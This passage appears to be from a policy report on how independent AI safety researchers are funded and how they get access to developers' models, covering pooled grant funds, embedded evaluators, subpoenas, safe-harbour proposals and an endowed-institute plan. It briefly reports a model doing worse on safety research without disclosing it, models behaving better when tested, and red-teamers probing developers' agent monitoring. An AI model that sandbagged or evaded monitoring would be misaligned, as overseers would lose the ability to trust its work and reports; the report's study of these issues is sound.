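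The case has limits as a model for Ines. The result suited the EPA, so it shows only that HEI could resist one of its two sponsors. The case also concerned pollution from many sources, including power stations, and involved no accusation of wrongdoing against any carmaker.

The evidence that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests came from outside the Health Effects Institute (HEI). In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that two Volkswagen diesel models gave off far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed. A nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had paid for the tests. The following year, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat in official tests. HEI's job was to study health, so a donor who wants someone to catch this kind of cheating has to pay for that separately.

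### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million. According to *AI Safety Fund*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, the money came from the Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first, so applicants could deal with people who did not work for the donors. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

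In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million in total. The Forum refers to "a rigorous review process" but doesn't say who the reviewers were, or whether a donor could see or block a proposal. The philanthropic donors may also have some say, but the announcement doesn't describe any role for them in the decisions.

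Meridian's departure changes Ines's position even if nobody at the Forum wants to interfere. Suppose Halden belongs to the Forum, and Ines proposes to study whether developers finish their safety tests before they release models. Under Meridian, a reviewer who backed her would have annoyed a client. Now the proposal goes to the Forum, which exists to serve Halden and its competitors, and the Forum's staff would have to explain to its members why it was funding the study. Ines might expect this and propose something else, without the Forum ever having to turn her down.

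Some of the funded projects could embarrass a donor whose model does badly. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme against their users, and the University of Illinois is studying how well agents can hack. But judging by their titles, all 11 projects are about models, tools or threats, and none is about whether a company kept its promises.

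The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent obstacles in safety and security. This may be a sensible use of a small sum, but it leaves less room for researchers who want to choose their own subjects.

The donors did not intend the fund to be permanent. At a spending rate of 4%, an endowment of $10 million would provide $400,000 a year, less than the average grant in the latest round, which was at least $450,000. The donors could support a couple of dozen projects soon or one small project a year indefinitely, and they reasonably chose the first. But a researcher can't plan a career around a fund that is running out of money.

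FAR.AI, one of the 11 winners, spreads the risk in another way, by raising money from several funders separately. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the AI Safety Fund as one of five main supporters. FAR.AI says having several funders helps it stay independent. It also plans a new team to work on ways to verify developers' safety claims, which is closer to Ines's subject than anything in the AI Safety Fund's list.

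FAR.AI's approach has an advantage over a single pool. If a fund with eight donors turns Ines down, she loses all eight at once, but if she applies to five funders who decide separately, she may still get some money even if four refuse. She would have to write five applications and up to five sets of reports. The funders may also be less separate than they look, since Schmidt Sciences gives to FAR.AI directly and also supports the AI Safety Fund.

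### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. According to the government announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the total had reached £27 million by February 2026, and the first round had funded 60 projects in eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

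OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) also back the programme, along with public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities, and venture investors. No developer could end it by leaving. If OpenAI had pulled out before the awards, about £21 million would have remained.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its researchers, called Research Sponsors, read the short initial proposals and helped applicants improve the best 101. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The sponsors could not sit on the assessment panel because they might have favoured projects they had helped write. HEI also separates its committees, but the separation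 here applies to choosing projects rather than judging results.

### What the donors can see and decide

Donors have a larger part in this process than HEI's sponsors do. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". It also lets the institute and its partners remove an applicant whose information does not satisfy their background checks. The guidance doesn't specify how much weight a funder's score carries, and a low score from a developer need not amount to a veto. But a developer can evidently see applications before they are decided. By applying, Ines would reveal to Halden what she planned to investigate, and Halden could prepare its answer or tidy its records before she started.

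OpenAI says its grant does not influence the selection process and only increases how many approved projects the programme can fund. That is plausible for the first round, because experts had already reviewed the proposals when OpenAI's money arrived. Anthropic and AWS backed the programme from the beginning, and its documents contain no similar statement from either company.

The money is also less pooled than one might assume from the headline figure. Canada's contribution of up to $1 million is only for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that handles it. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. Companies that apply may get venture capital in exchange for shares, while universities and nonprofits get grants. Some researchers may also sign a contract with a particular funder instead of the British government. If Ines's project were funded by Halden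 under a contract with Halden, she would be in almost the same position as when she started.

The rules on publication also vary. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. A funder may impose no restrictions, but researchers need to know the terms before they accept the grant, because afterwards they have staff to pay and little power to bargain.

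Some of the programme's advisers have ties to its donors or to the people it funds. Sydney Levine is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the first 60 grants. The advisers guide the programme's direction, and there is no sign that Bengio helped choose LawZero. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest when it reviews applications. The Carnegie Institution's expert panels also faced conflicts of interest.

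### A grant that can end in six weeks

The British government's contract gives researchers little security. Under its model agreement, DSIT, the department that includes the institute, pays monthly after the work is done and reviews the grant every month. Either side can end the agreement for any reason with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), which the department cut from three months. The department may also suspend the grant, or demand the money back, if one of the recipient's employees brings it "into disrepute".

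These terms protect taxpayers, and the department may never use them against a critic. A report that embarrassed only Halden would not obviously bring the government into disrepute, but one about the government's own institute praising a dangerous model might. Ines's university would have to decide whether to take that risk, since it would have to repay the grant if the department enforced the terms.

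The Alignment Project's contract is with the host university rather than the researcher, and it ends if she moves to another university. FHI's researchers likewise could not take their money out of Oxford, though they had far more at stake.

The AI Security Institute recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months when it pays for them directly. Two years would be long enough for Ines to follow several of Halden's releases, but six months would not be much better than a fellowship. In February 2026 the institute said that a second round would open that summer, but its *The Alignment Project* later stated that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". Someone who had turned down a job in the hope of a second grant would have had neither, though the institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

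The last obstacle is the subject of the research. The Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems do what people intend and on keeping control of those that don't. It accepts policy research that fits these aims. The three projects the institute chose to publicise are LawZero's design for a safer AI system, work by economists on rules and incentives for AI, and a more predictable method of training. This is the kind of undirected, long-range work that Abraham Flexner wanted to support, but little of it needs a company's private records, and no developer would mind paying for it.

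### The three funds compared

| | Health Effects Institute | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that pay | Motor manufacturers | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and others |
| Other donors | The EPA, which regulates the manufacturers | Charities and Jaan Tallinn | Governments, charities and venture investors |
| Who chooses projects | A committee of scientists independent of the sponsors | Reviewers the Forum has not named | A selection board, after funders have had a chance to score applications |
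| Duration | Since 1980, as long as the sponsors keep paying | Since 2023, with the remaining money now being spent | One round, with projects of up to about two years |
| Findings that embarrassed a donor | The Six Cities reanalysis went against the industry's case | The latest grants could expose weak models, but none is for a study of a donor's conduct | Too early to tell, since the first grants date from February 2026 |

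HEI is the best of these funds, although, like the others, it is not an endowment. It has lasted because its sponsors kept finding it useful. The two AI funds are very young, whereas HEI had been running for twenty years when it published the reanalysis.

The biggest difference is the governments' power over the companies. The EPA could regulate carmakers whether or not they cooperated. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make developers share their models and relies on their goodwill. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, so it wants access to models as well as money from several of the project's donors. If it paid for Ines's report and Halden was offended, Halden could retaliate by withholding its models from the institute's testing programme while still contributing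 to the fund.

### When all the donors agree

Pooled funding protects Ines best when she writes about Halden alone, because the other developers in the pool have no reason to object. It protects her much less when her findings would cost every developer money.

The tobacco industry shows what companies will do when they share an interest like this. In the 1990s the American workplace safety regulator considered limits on smoking at work. *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (Barnes, Glantz and Hammond, 2007) describes how the 16 Cities Study of exposure to smoke grew out of the industry's plan to stop any such rule. The tobacco company R. J. Reynolds originated the study and kept substantial control of it throughout.

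The study combined data from workplaces that restricted smoking with data from those that did not. This made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home, which the industry could cite as a reason not to restrict smoking at work. Barnes and colleagues analysed the data properly and found that smoke-free workplaces would halve total exposure for people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others. Reynolds's competitors had no reason to expose the misleading analysis, because they benefited from it as much as Reynolds did.

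There is no evidence that an AI developer has controlled a study in this way through either fund. But the developers could protect a shared interest much less visibly by paying for good research on other questions, because a critic would find nothing wrong with any of the grants.

Adding governments and charities as funders helps only if they would welcome the finding that the companies fear, and governments may not. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, argued in the press release about OpenAI's contribution that AI will fall short of its potential unless the public trusts it. He wants safety research to make AI trustworthy, which is a good reason to fund it. But a government that hopes for wider use of AI could be disappointed by a study that gave people grounds to trust it less. Charities with money invested in AI companies also have reason to be disappointed.

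A pool for researchers like Ines would therefore need at least one large donor that gains when someone catches a developer breaking its promises. A regulator with legal powers would be the obvious choice, and insurers that have to pay for accidents might be another. The companies should pay by a fixed formula, such as a share of their revenue, and commit for at least five years. Halden could then not cut its contribution after a bad report, but it could still leave when its commitment ended. Only an irrevocable gift, like the one in Wallsten's 2026 proposal, would prevent that.

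The fund should also copy HEI's committee structure and keep donors from seeing any applications. It should promise every researcher the same right to publish, regardless of which donor's money pays for the grant. Its founding rules, like those of an endowed institute, should list developers' conduct among the topics it funds.

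## Outside evaluators and access to developers' models

A secure salary from a fund or an endowment would not give Ines access to Halden's test records. What she could criticise would still depend on what Halden had published and what it let outsiders see.

### Criticism from public documents

Developers publish safety policies and reports on new models, and anyone can check one against the other. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and who decides what to do about the results. The six researchers, most of them at Australian universities, worked from OpenAI's public documents. They declared no funding for the work and no competing interests.

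They compared the April 2025 version of the framework with MIT's catalogue of AI risks, which has 24 categories. They then assessed whether each passage in the framework demands an action from OpenAI's decision-makers, which leaves them no way to avoid it, or only requests, encourages or allows it.

By this measure, the framework requests tests in 3 of the 24 categories and requires none. It lets OpenAI's chief executive reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it, although the board may reverse the decision. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. To do so, OpenAI must publicly admit the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

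The findings about who can overrule whom are useful, and readers can check them against the text. The other findings are weaker. The MIT catalogue includes environmental harm and unequal performance across social groups, which a policy on catastrophes was not meant to cover, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for some other risks elsewhere. They base their conclusion that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm mainly on the fact that OpenAI had dropped the word "medium" from the text. Almost any voluntary policy would also fail a test of whether it guarantees anything.

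The paper also wrongly states that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board's safety committee, citing an announcement from May 2024. OpenAI reorganised the committee that September, with Zico Kolter as chair and without Altman. Anyone who works only from public documents can miss a later one, and OpenAI could have corrected the mistake quickly if the researchers had shown it a draft. OpenAI does not seem to have replied to the paper publicly.

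For the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 33 indicators, mostly from public sources, and a panel of outside experts graded seven AI developers. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. Meta and xAI got Ds, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

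Google DeepMind told The Guardian that its safety work went well beyond what the index had captured. That may be true, because a grade based on public evidence partly measures how much a company publishes. The Future of Life Institute (2025) tried to fill the gaps with a questionnaire and published the answers. OpenAI wrote in its answers that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested early versions of its o3 model. But companies can decline to answer, or describe their work too favorably. The institute also campaigns for strict regulation, so a company that gets a D might reasonably question the choice of indicators.

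Neither project needed a developer's permission or money. If Halden had published its release date and its test dates, Ines could have written her report the same way. But companies rarely publish the dates of their safety tests, and without them she would have had nothing to compare with the release date.

### METR and its money

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, depends on donations and works much more closely with developers than anyone relying on public documents can. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also declines donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard charities, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

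Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite view of payment. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in established industries. Accountants, for example, charge the companies they audit. But the law requires most large companies to have an audit, whereas a developer who dislikes an evaluator can do without one.

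METR's rule is expensive to keep. Barnes, its founder, explains that METR has to compete with developers for staff because it needs people who understand the newest safety research. Donors committed about $71 million over six months in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. If METR invested all of that and spent 4% a year, it would have $2.8 million a year, or less than $90,000 for each of the 30 or more staff named on its website, before it paid for anything else. So METR doesn't depend on developers' money, but it still has to keep finding new donors.

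METR makes one exception: it accepts free use of developers' models, in an amount it describes as significant. A developer could withdraw this access after an unfavorable report, and METR would then have to pay for it or run fewer tests.

METR has also said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a Berkeley centre it shares with some developers' staff (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, and in a field this small, it would struggle to find experts who had no friends at Anthropic. But evaluators may find it harder to accuse a company of breaking its promises if they socialise with the people who made them.

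### Access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The consulting firm Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

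Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools that its risk assessors use, according to Sizov (2026), a reporter for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would talk to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

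These are good terms for someone in Ines's position, because the date a safety test ended is not customer data, legal advice or a model design. If the categories are as narrow as these examples suggest, she could publish the nine days in full.

Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges had already objected to this comparison in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first promised the access. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank has no such power over its examiners. The October terms answered some of the worries about censorship but left Anthropic in control of the access. Anthropic also chose METR, and a developer that expected trouble could choose a friendlier evaluator next time, which the public might not notice.

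### What METR has reported

METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times before October, with less access. METR (2026) published its bluntest criticism in May. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little danger of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR found the survey's sample too small, its questions too crude and its framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had had only Anthropic's evidence. They accepted it because it was also supported by METR's own tests and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published both its original review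 and an updated one so readers could see what it had thought before the corrections.

METR has also tested whether developers can catch their own AI agents misbehaving. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. In the autumn, someone from METR and someone from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed weaknesses that nobody had reported before. Developers can use such findings, so they may welcome such criticism more than a report that they broke a rule.

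In a larger exercise, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staff numbers and test scores. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although its staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

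Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it described in October. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to do research faster. METR could still give its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

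Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but each company had to approve any non-public information that METR disclosed. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Such approval rights can have very different results, so a researcher who signs a similar agreement can't know beforehand whether redactions will hide something important.

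One comparison in METR's November work is close to what Ines does. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's best estimate in that version was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

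Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers more confidence than the company had. Nobody outside could have known that without seeing the private report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

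METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence, arithmetic and choice of words, and it is encouraging that Anthropic has kept inviting it back. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in both of its reviews of the company's claims about automated research, so these reviews don't show how Anthropic would react if METR publicly called one of its models too dangerous to release.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She concludes that evaluators can't simply verify a company's claims as an accountant checks a balance sheet. They have to use their judgement, and other experts can't correct that judgement unless they see the evidence. If she is right, when a report is heavily redacted, the public has to trust METR instead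 of Anthropic.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026 Altman promised to go further and match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who get some of the same internal access as staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the assessors agree on the subject of each study, disclose conflicts of interest, take cooling-off periods and publish. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication.

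| Assessor | What it will study | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run |
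| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the clearest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will take no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks. Transluce's staff will read the models' private reasoning and many records of past tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

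OpenAI will see the report before publication and can request redactions of anything not public. Transluce expects that this could limit the evidence it shares, but it is allowed to say if a restriction meaningfully affected its conclusions. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company and can also hear complaints about redactions.

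Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), other safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but is glad the agreements exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an outside check. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. Turning down that much money shows some independence, but a company that might one day buy its assessor still has an unusual kind of influence over it.

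Apollo's deal with OpenAI has a condition that would matter a great deal to Ines. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as an essential part of the deal.

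Suppose an engineer at Halden mentions to Ines over coffee that the tests ended nine days after the release. Under Apollo's terms, she would need Halden's confirmation or a document showing the date before she could publish this. The rule has a fair purpose, since people misremember and shouldn't find their gossip in a public report. But staff often know about a broken promise before anyone writes it down, and Halden would have little reason to confirm this one. Ines could still write that Halden had declined to confirm something about the timing of its tests, and careful readers might guess that they ended after the release.

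Transluce's staff do not start until early December, and Apollo's team has months of work ahead, so it is too early to judge how OpenAI will use its rights. The terms at least allow the assessors to report how it does so.

### Bans, contracts and subpoenas

Most researchers have no special agreement with a developer and use its models as ordinary customers. They accept terms of service that usually forbid trying to get around the company's safeguards. But a researcher testing whether the safeguards work has to try to get around them, and the company may not be able to tell whether she is a researcher or a criminal.

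In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had warned users who tried to make its new o1 model reveal its private reasoning. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. OpenAI had said it hid the reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly to monitor what the model was thinking. Those reasons are understandable, but the warnings could also deter people looking for flaws.

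Contracts with former employees can do the same, as OpenAI's old exit agreements did. An institute that hires from developers should ask every recruit what they have signed and pay a lawyer to read it. Otherwise it might promise someone seven years of independence and then learn that she can't write about her former employer.

Critics who have signed no agreement with a developer can still face legal demands from it for documents or testimony. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for a small campaign group called Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home during dinner. The subpoena covered his private messages about a California AI safety bill, among other things. The Future of Life Institute also received one.

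Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed its restructuring and whether they were working with Musk. A company can fairly ask whether a rival is secretly paying its critics, but answering that would not obviously require Calvin's messages about a California bill. Some of the groups also said they had no link to Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

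Even a subpoena that leads nowhere may force a nonprofit with five staff to spend months collecting emails and paying lawyers. Tyler Johnston, who runs one of the other groups, the Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover it because of the dispute. An endowed institute could survive such costs much better, but only if it set aside money for legal defence before it published anything controversial.

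### A safe harbour for testing

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy for some of these problems in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They asked developers to make two promises:

- A legal safe harbour: the company will not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow reasonable rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before they publish it.
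- A technical safe harbour: the company will not close such people's accounts, or will at least give them a fair appeal. An independent body, such as a university, could decide who counts as a genuine researcher, so that a company would not be choosing its own critics.

Developers already made similar promises to people who looked for ordinary security holes, such as a way to steal passwords. The proposal would extend those promises to people who look for other faults, such as a model giving racist answers or helping someone make a poison. Companies could still punish criminals, because the protection would cover only people who followed the rules.

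More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in support, but the results have been modest. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI widened its existing promise to cover some research on model safety. In October 2024, American copyright officials refused to exempt AI safety testing from a law against breaking digital locks. They reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts, not from that law. In January 2026, HackerOne, a firm that organises rewards for finding security flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing that companies can choose to adopt.

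All this remains voluntary and covers only tests of models. It would help someone who tricked Halden's model into describing a weapon, but not someone who compared two dates. A promise not to close an account also does little for a researcher who needs records that customers can't see.

### Developers' models as research tools

Outside evaluators also use developers' models to write code, sort documents and search through thousands of test results. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the study of research speed, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. METR therefore appears to have examined evidence about Anthropic partly with Anthropic's product. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results, and METR's staff could check the calculations.

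But a model may not work equally hard on every subject. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when the task looked like work on making models more capable. An earlier OpenAI model had shown almost no difference.

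OpenAI found this in its own model and, to its credit, published it. An outside researcher might never have noticed. If Ines's software worked badly, she would probably blame herself or the difficulty of the problem. An effective safety method could also look useless because a model had tested it with less than full effort.

She could protect herself by giving a sample of the same tasks to models from two other developers, or to an open-weight model run on her own computers. She could also describe some of the tasks in neutral terms and see whether the results improve. These checks would take extra time and computing, which an institute should budget for. They would not help if every good model had the same fault.

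### Which questions need a developer's help

Apollo Research, which tests finished models, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its public release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether anyone is monitoring all of its agents. And a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo's experience gives its argument weight, but it also has an interest in the conclusion because it sells its services and wants embedded access. Even so, the first two points are hard to dispute.

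Plenty of other safety questions need much less:

| What the researcher needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Internal access | Whether a company finished its tests on time, if it keeps the dates private. Whether training rewarded a model for deception. How the company responded when its own agents misbehaved. |
| Public or open-weight models | Whether users can trick a released model into giving dangerous help. Whether a new method of monitoring agents works. Whether a common safety test misses harmful answers. |
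| Neither | Whether a safety policy lets the chief executive overrule the experts. Whether a company has kept the promises it made in public. What the law should require. Most mathematical work on AI safety. |

Open-weight models deserve more attention than critics of companies usually give them. A researcher can keep a copy of the model and examine its internals. But Halden's newest model may behave differently, so her results would support a general warning about AI better than an accusation against Halden.

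Questions can also move from one row to another. If a law made every developer publish the dates of its safety tests, Ines's investigation would need no access at all. The same would be true if an employee leaked the dates, though the employee might face serious consequences. Developers can also make questions require more access by publishing less.

In a 2026 proposal for an endowed institute, Wallsten claims that it would need no access to developers. That is correct for everything in the bottom row. With a secure income, the institute's researchers could read policies, keep a record of promises and run experiments on open-weight models for decades without anyone's permission. They could leave companies' internal records to evaluators such as METR, and compare the evaluators' reports with the companies' public statements.

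That division of labour would suit Ines if she had no account at Halden. She could publish the release date and Halden's promise to finish its tests before release, and ask when the tests ended. An evaluator with access might then look for the answer. If Halden redacted the date, the evaluator could say so, and readers would know that the company did not want the question answered.

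## Wallsten's 2026 proposal for an endowed institute

Scott Wallsten is an economist who runs the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), he proposes a research institute with 14 resident scholars, a budget of about $12 million a year and an endowment of $250 million. He suggests that AI developers pay for it with a gift they could never take back. He compares it to the Institute for Advanced Study, on a much smaller scale, and contrasts it with plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. One of those plans would have a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff.

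### Governance rather than models

Wallsten points out that people use "AI safety" for at least four kinds of work: making AI systems pursue the intended goals, testing them for dangerous abilities, making them reliable in use, and designing institutions to govern their development. His scholars would do only the last, though they would also ask whether AI development needs governing at all.

Wallsten's main example is the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that became independent in 1948 and worked on nuclear strategy. Over about 15 years, its researchers and their associates developed ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. He thinks these ideas made nuclear treaties possible and that AI policy has nothing comparable.

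Wallsten expects the institute to produce a yearly assessment of whether developers' safety policies constrain them, mathematical models of competition between developers, scenarios for regulators, and reports on what went wrong in incidents. Ines's report on Halden would fit well into the yearly assessment. But Wallsten worries that institutes drift towards questions that are easy to answer. A director who shared this worry might tell Ines that comparing two dates was too small a subject.

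None of this work would need developers' private models, training data or large computers. Wallsten argues that the nuclear strategists "did not need enriched uranium" to work out deterrence. That is true, but they did use secret information from the US Air Force, which also paid for most of RAND's early work, so RAND is a poor example of research without money or access from the organisation under study. Wallsten acknowledges other failings, including RAND's misjudgements about Vietnam and its staff's moves in and out of government.

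### Why he wants a separate institution

Wallsten rejects housing the institute in a government, a university or an industry-funded body. Governments change their minds, as the United States did when it created an AI Safety Institute in 2023, then renamed it and changed its mission in June 2025. Universities can close a group they find awkward, as Oxford did with FHI. Industry-funded bodies tend to seek consensus, and his example is the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded and still help to fund. He also wants the institute to be far from Washington and Brussels, so that scholars don't spend their time networking with the officials they study.

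Others have proposed different kinds of institution. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the US Commerce Department sponsor a national laboratory. The laboratory would study AI and its security risks, but it would also promote American AI products abroad, which could make it reluctant to criticise the companies that sell them. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* proposes that donors set up a body at once and work out its methods as it goes. That body would mainly coordinate governments, whereas Wallsten's institute would leave scholars to pursue their own questions.

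Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Wallsten. He returned to the subject in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, after the White House released a national policy framework for AI. He argued that export controls, military contracts and energy permits already steer the technology, and that nobody can tell whether these decisions work together.

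### Fourteen scholars for $12 million

Wallsten's budget for a normal year, once the institute is fully staffed, is:

| | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 10 senior scholars | $2.50 million |
| 4 postdoctoral researchers | $0.50 million |
| 20 to 30 visitors | $1.50 million |
| Computing, data and library access | $0.30 million |
| Editors, workshops and contact with policymakers | $1.57 million |
| Leadership, administration and board | $2.45 million |
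| Building, travel, benefits and reserve | $2.80 million |
| Total | $11.62 million |

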